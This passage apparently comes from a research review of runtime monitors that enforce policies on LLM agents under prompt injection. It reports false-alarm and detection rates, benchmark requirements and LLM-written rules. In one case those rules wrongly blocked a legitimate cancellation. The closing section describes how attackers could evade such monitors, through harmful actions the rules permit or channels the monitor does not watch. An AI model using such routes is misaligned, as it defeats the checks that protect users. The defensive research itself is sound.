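| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

Adding a condition reduced false alarms by a larger percentage than detections. For payments, false alarms fell by 45% and detections by 12%. This difference matters because an added condition can never make a rule fire more often, so fewer false alarms alone would prove little. GPT-4o had only 25 harmless banking runs, but false alarms also fell in other models' runs. Across 700 harmless banking runs by all models, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms. These figures assume that nobody has planted a fake account record, which would defeat the simple version of the rule.

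In 52.4% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, a general rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired at that call. A live monitor could have intervened in both cases. But some of the early alarms may have flagged something the user wanted. Replay also can't show what an agent would do after a block. In FORGE's airline test, agents completed the task in 52 of the 68 trials in which FORGE blocked them.

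### Requirements that don't need a trace

Many benchmarks don't contain a policy that a monitor could enforce. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 security and safety benchmarks for agents and found that 61% give the agent no security or safety requirements. Another 24% give only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", a word they don't define. Anyone testing a monitor on these benchmarks has to invent the policy first.

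Hong and colleagues examined requirements for three agents: τ²-Bench's airline agent, a voice assistant for cars, and an assistant for medical records. They judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. Five of the 93 needed rules about the order of calls or the flow of information. The other 88 needed only simple checks, such as having the cancellation tool verify that a ticket belongs to the customer.

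This is a reason not to write a trace query for every requirement. But the three agents have a limited set of tasks and tools, and the airline's database already records much of what matters, such as whether a flight has departed. Checking agents that pass untrusted text to each other is likely to require more history. The medical assistant's policy is also artificial, because a language model wrote it.

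Some of the simple checks also rely on the agent more than a trace rule would. To verify who owns a ticket, Hong and colleagues added a user number to the cancellation tool's arguments, which the agent fills in. An agent that copied the owner's number from the booking would pass the check even if someone else had requested the cancellation. A trace rule could take the number from the login event instead.

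The simple checks gave results similar to FORGE's. Without the checks, GPT-4o broke at least one enforceable requirement in 52% of airline tasks and GPT-5 in 20%. With them, task success rose from 36% to 48% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 70% for GPT-5, though neither difference is statistically significant with 50 tasks. For the car assistant, success rose from 59% to 72%, a statistically significant increase. Hong and colleagues suggest that an error message explaining a refusal helps the agent find an acceptable alternative.

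### When a model writes the rules

Someone still has to turn a written policy into rules. Palumbo and colleagues tested whether a language model could do this for the airline:

1. The model splits the policy into numbered requirements and writes rules for them. The system checks that every requirement has a rule and every rule has a requirement.
2. The model describes each rule in plain language without access to the original text, and the system compares the description with the requirement.
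3. The system uses recorded runs to check assumptions about tools, message roles and result fields.
4. The model judges the recorded actions using the written policy alone. The system revises the rules until their verdicts agree with the model's, or until it attributes a disagreement to a labeling error.

They repeated the process five times and tested each set of rules on three new tasks, with five trials per task. The hand-written policy and two of the translated policies succeeded in all 15 trials. The other three translated policies succeeded in 14, 13 and 10.

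Seven of the eight failures came from the same task, in which the translated rules blocked a legitimate cancellation. The main mistake in the translation was to require an accepted reason, such as illness, for every cancellation. The airline requires one only if the customer relies on travel insurance, and someone who booked within the past 24 hours can cancel without one.

Every translated policy agreed with the model's judgments on all the recorded actions. But the records contained only three attempted cancellations, all of which violated the policy, so a rule that blocked every cancellation would have agreed too. A permitted cancellation in the records could have exposed that mistake. The same model wrote the rules and judged the actions, so if it misread a requirement both times, the error would also have gone unnoticed.

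These tests measured task success, so they were better at revealing rules that were too strict than rules that were too lenient. A missing prohibition affects the results only if an agent attempts the action that should have been forbidden and the benchmark detects it.

### Attackers who know the rules

Researchers have criticized tests of this family of defenses for using fixed sets of attacks, because an attacker who knows the defense can adapt to it. In an evaluation cited by Palumbo and colleagues, attacks adapted to 12 published defenses bypassed all of them with success rates above 90%. Most of those defenses try to detect injected text or train the model to resist it.

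FORGE's structural rules should be harder to bypass in the same way, because rewording an instruction doesn't change which file the agent read or which address it wrote to. An attacker would instead look for harmful actions that the rules permit, such as booking the expensive hotel on the user's own dates. AgentDojo happens to include that attack, but nobody has yet searched systematically for others that FORGE's policies would allow.

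An attacker could also look for a channel that FORGE doesn't monitor, such as a network connection that code inside a tool opens directly. FORGE's tests mostly used agents with a fixed set of tools, so they reveal little about how often a coding agent that can run its own programs would find such a channel.
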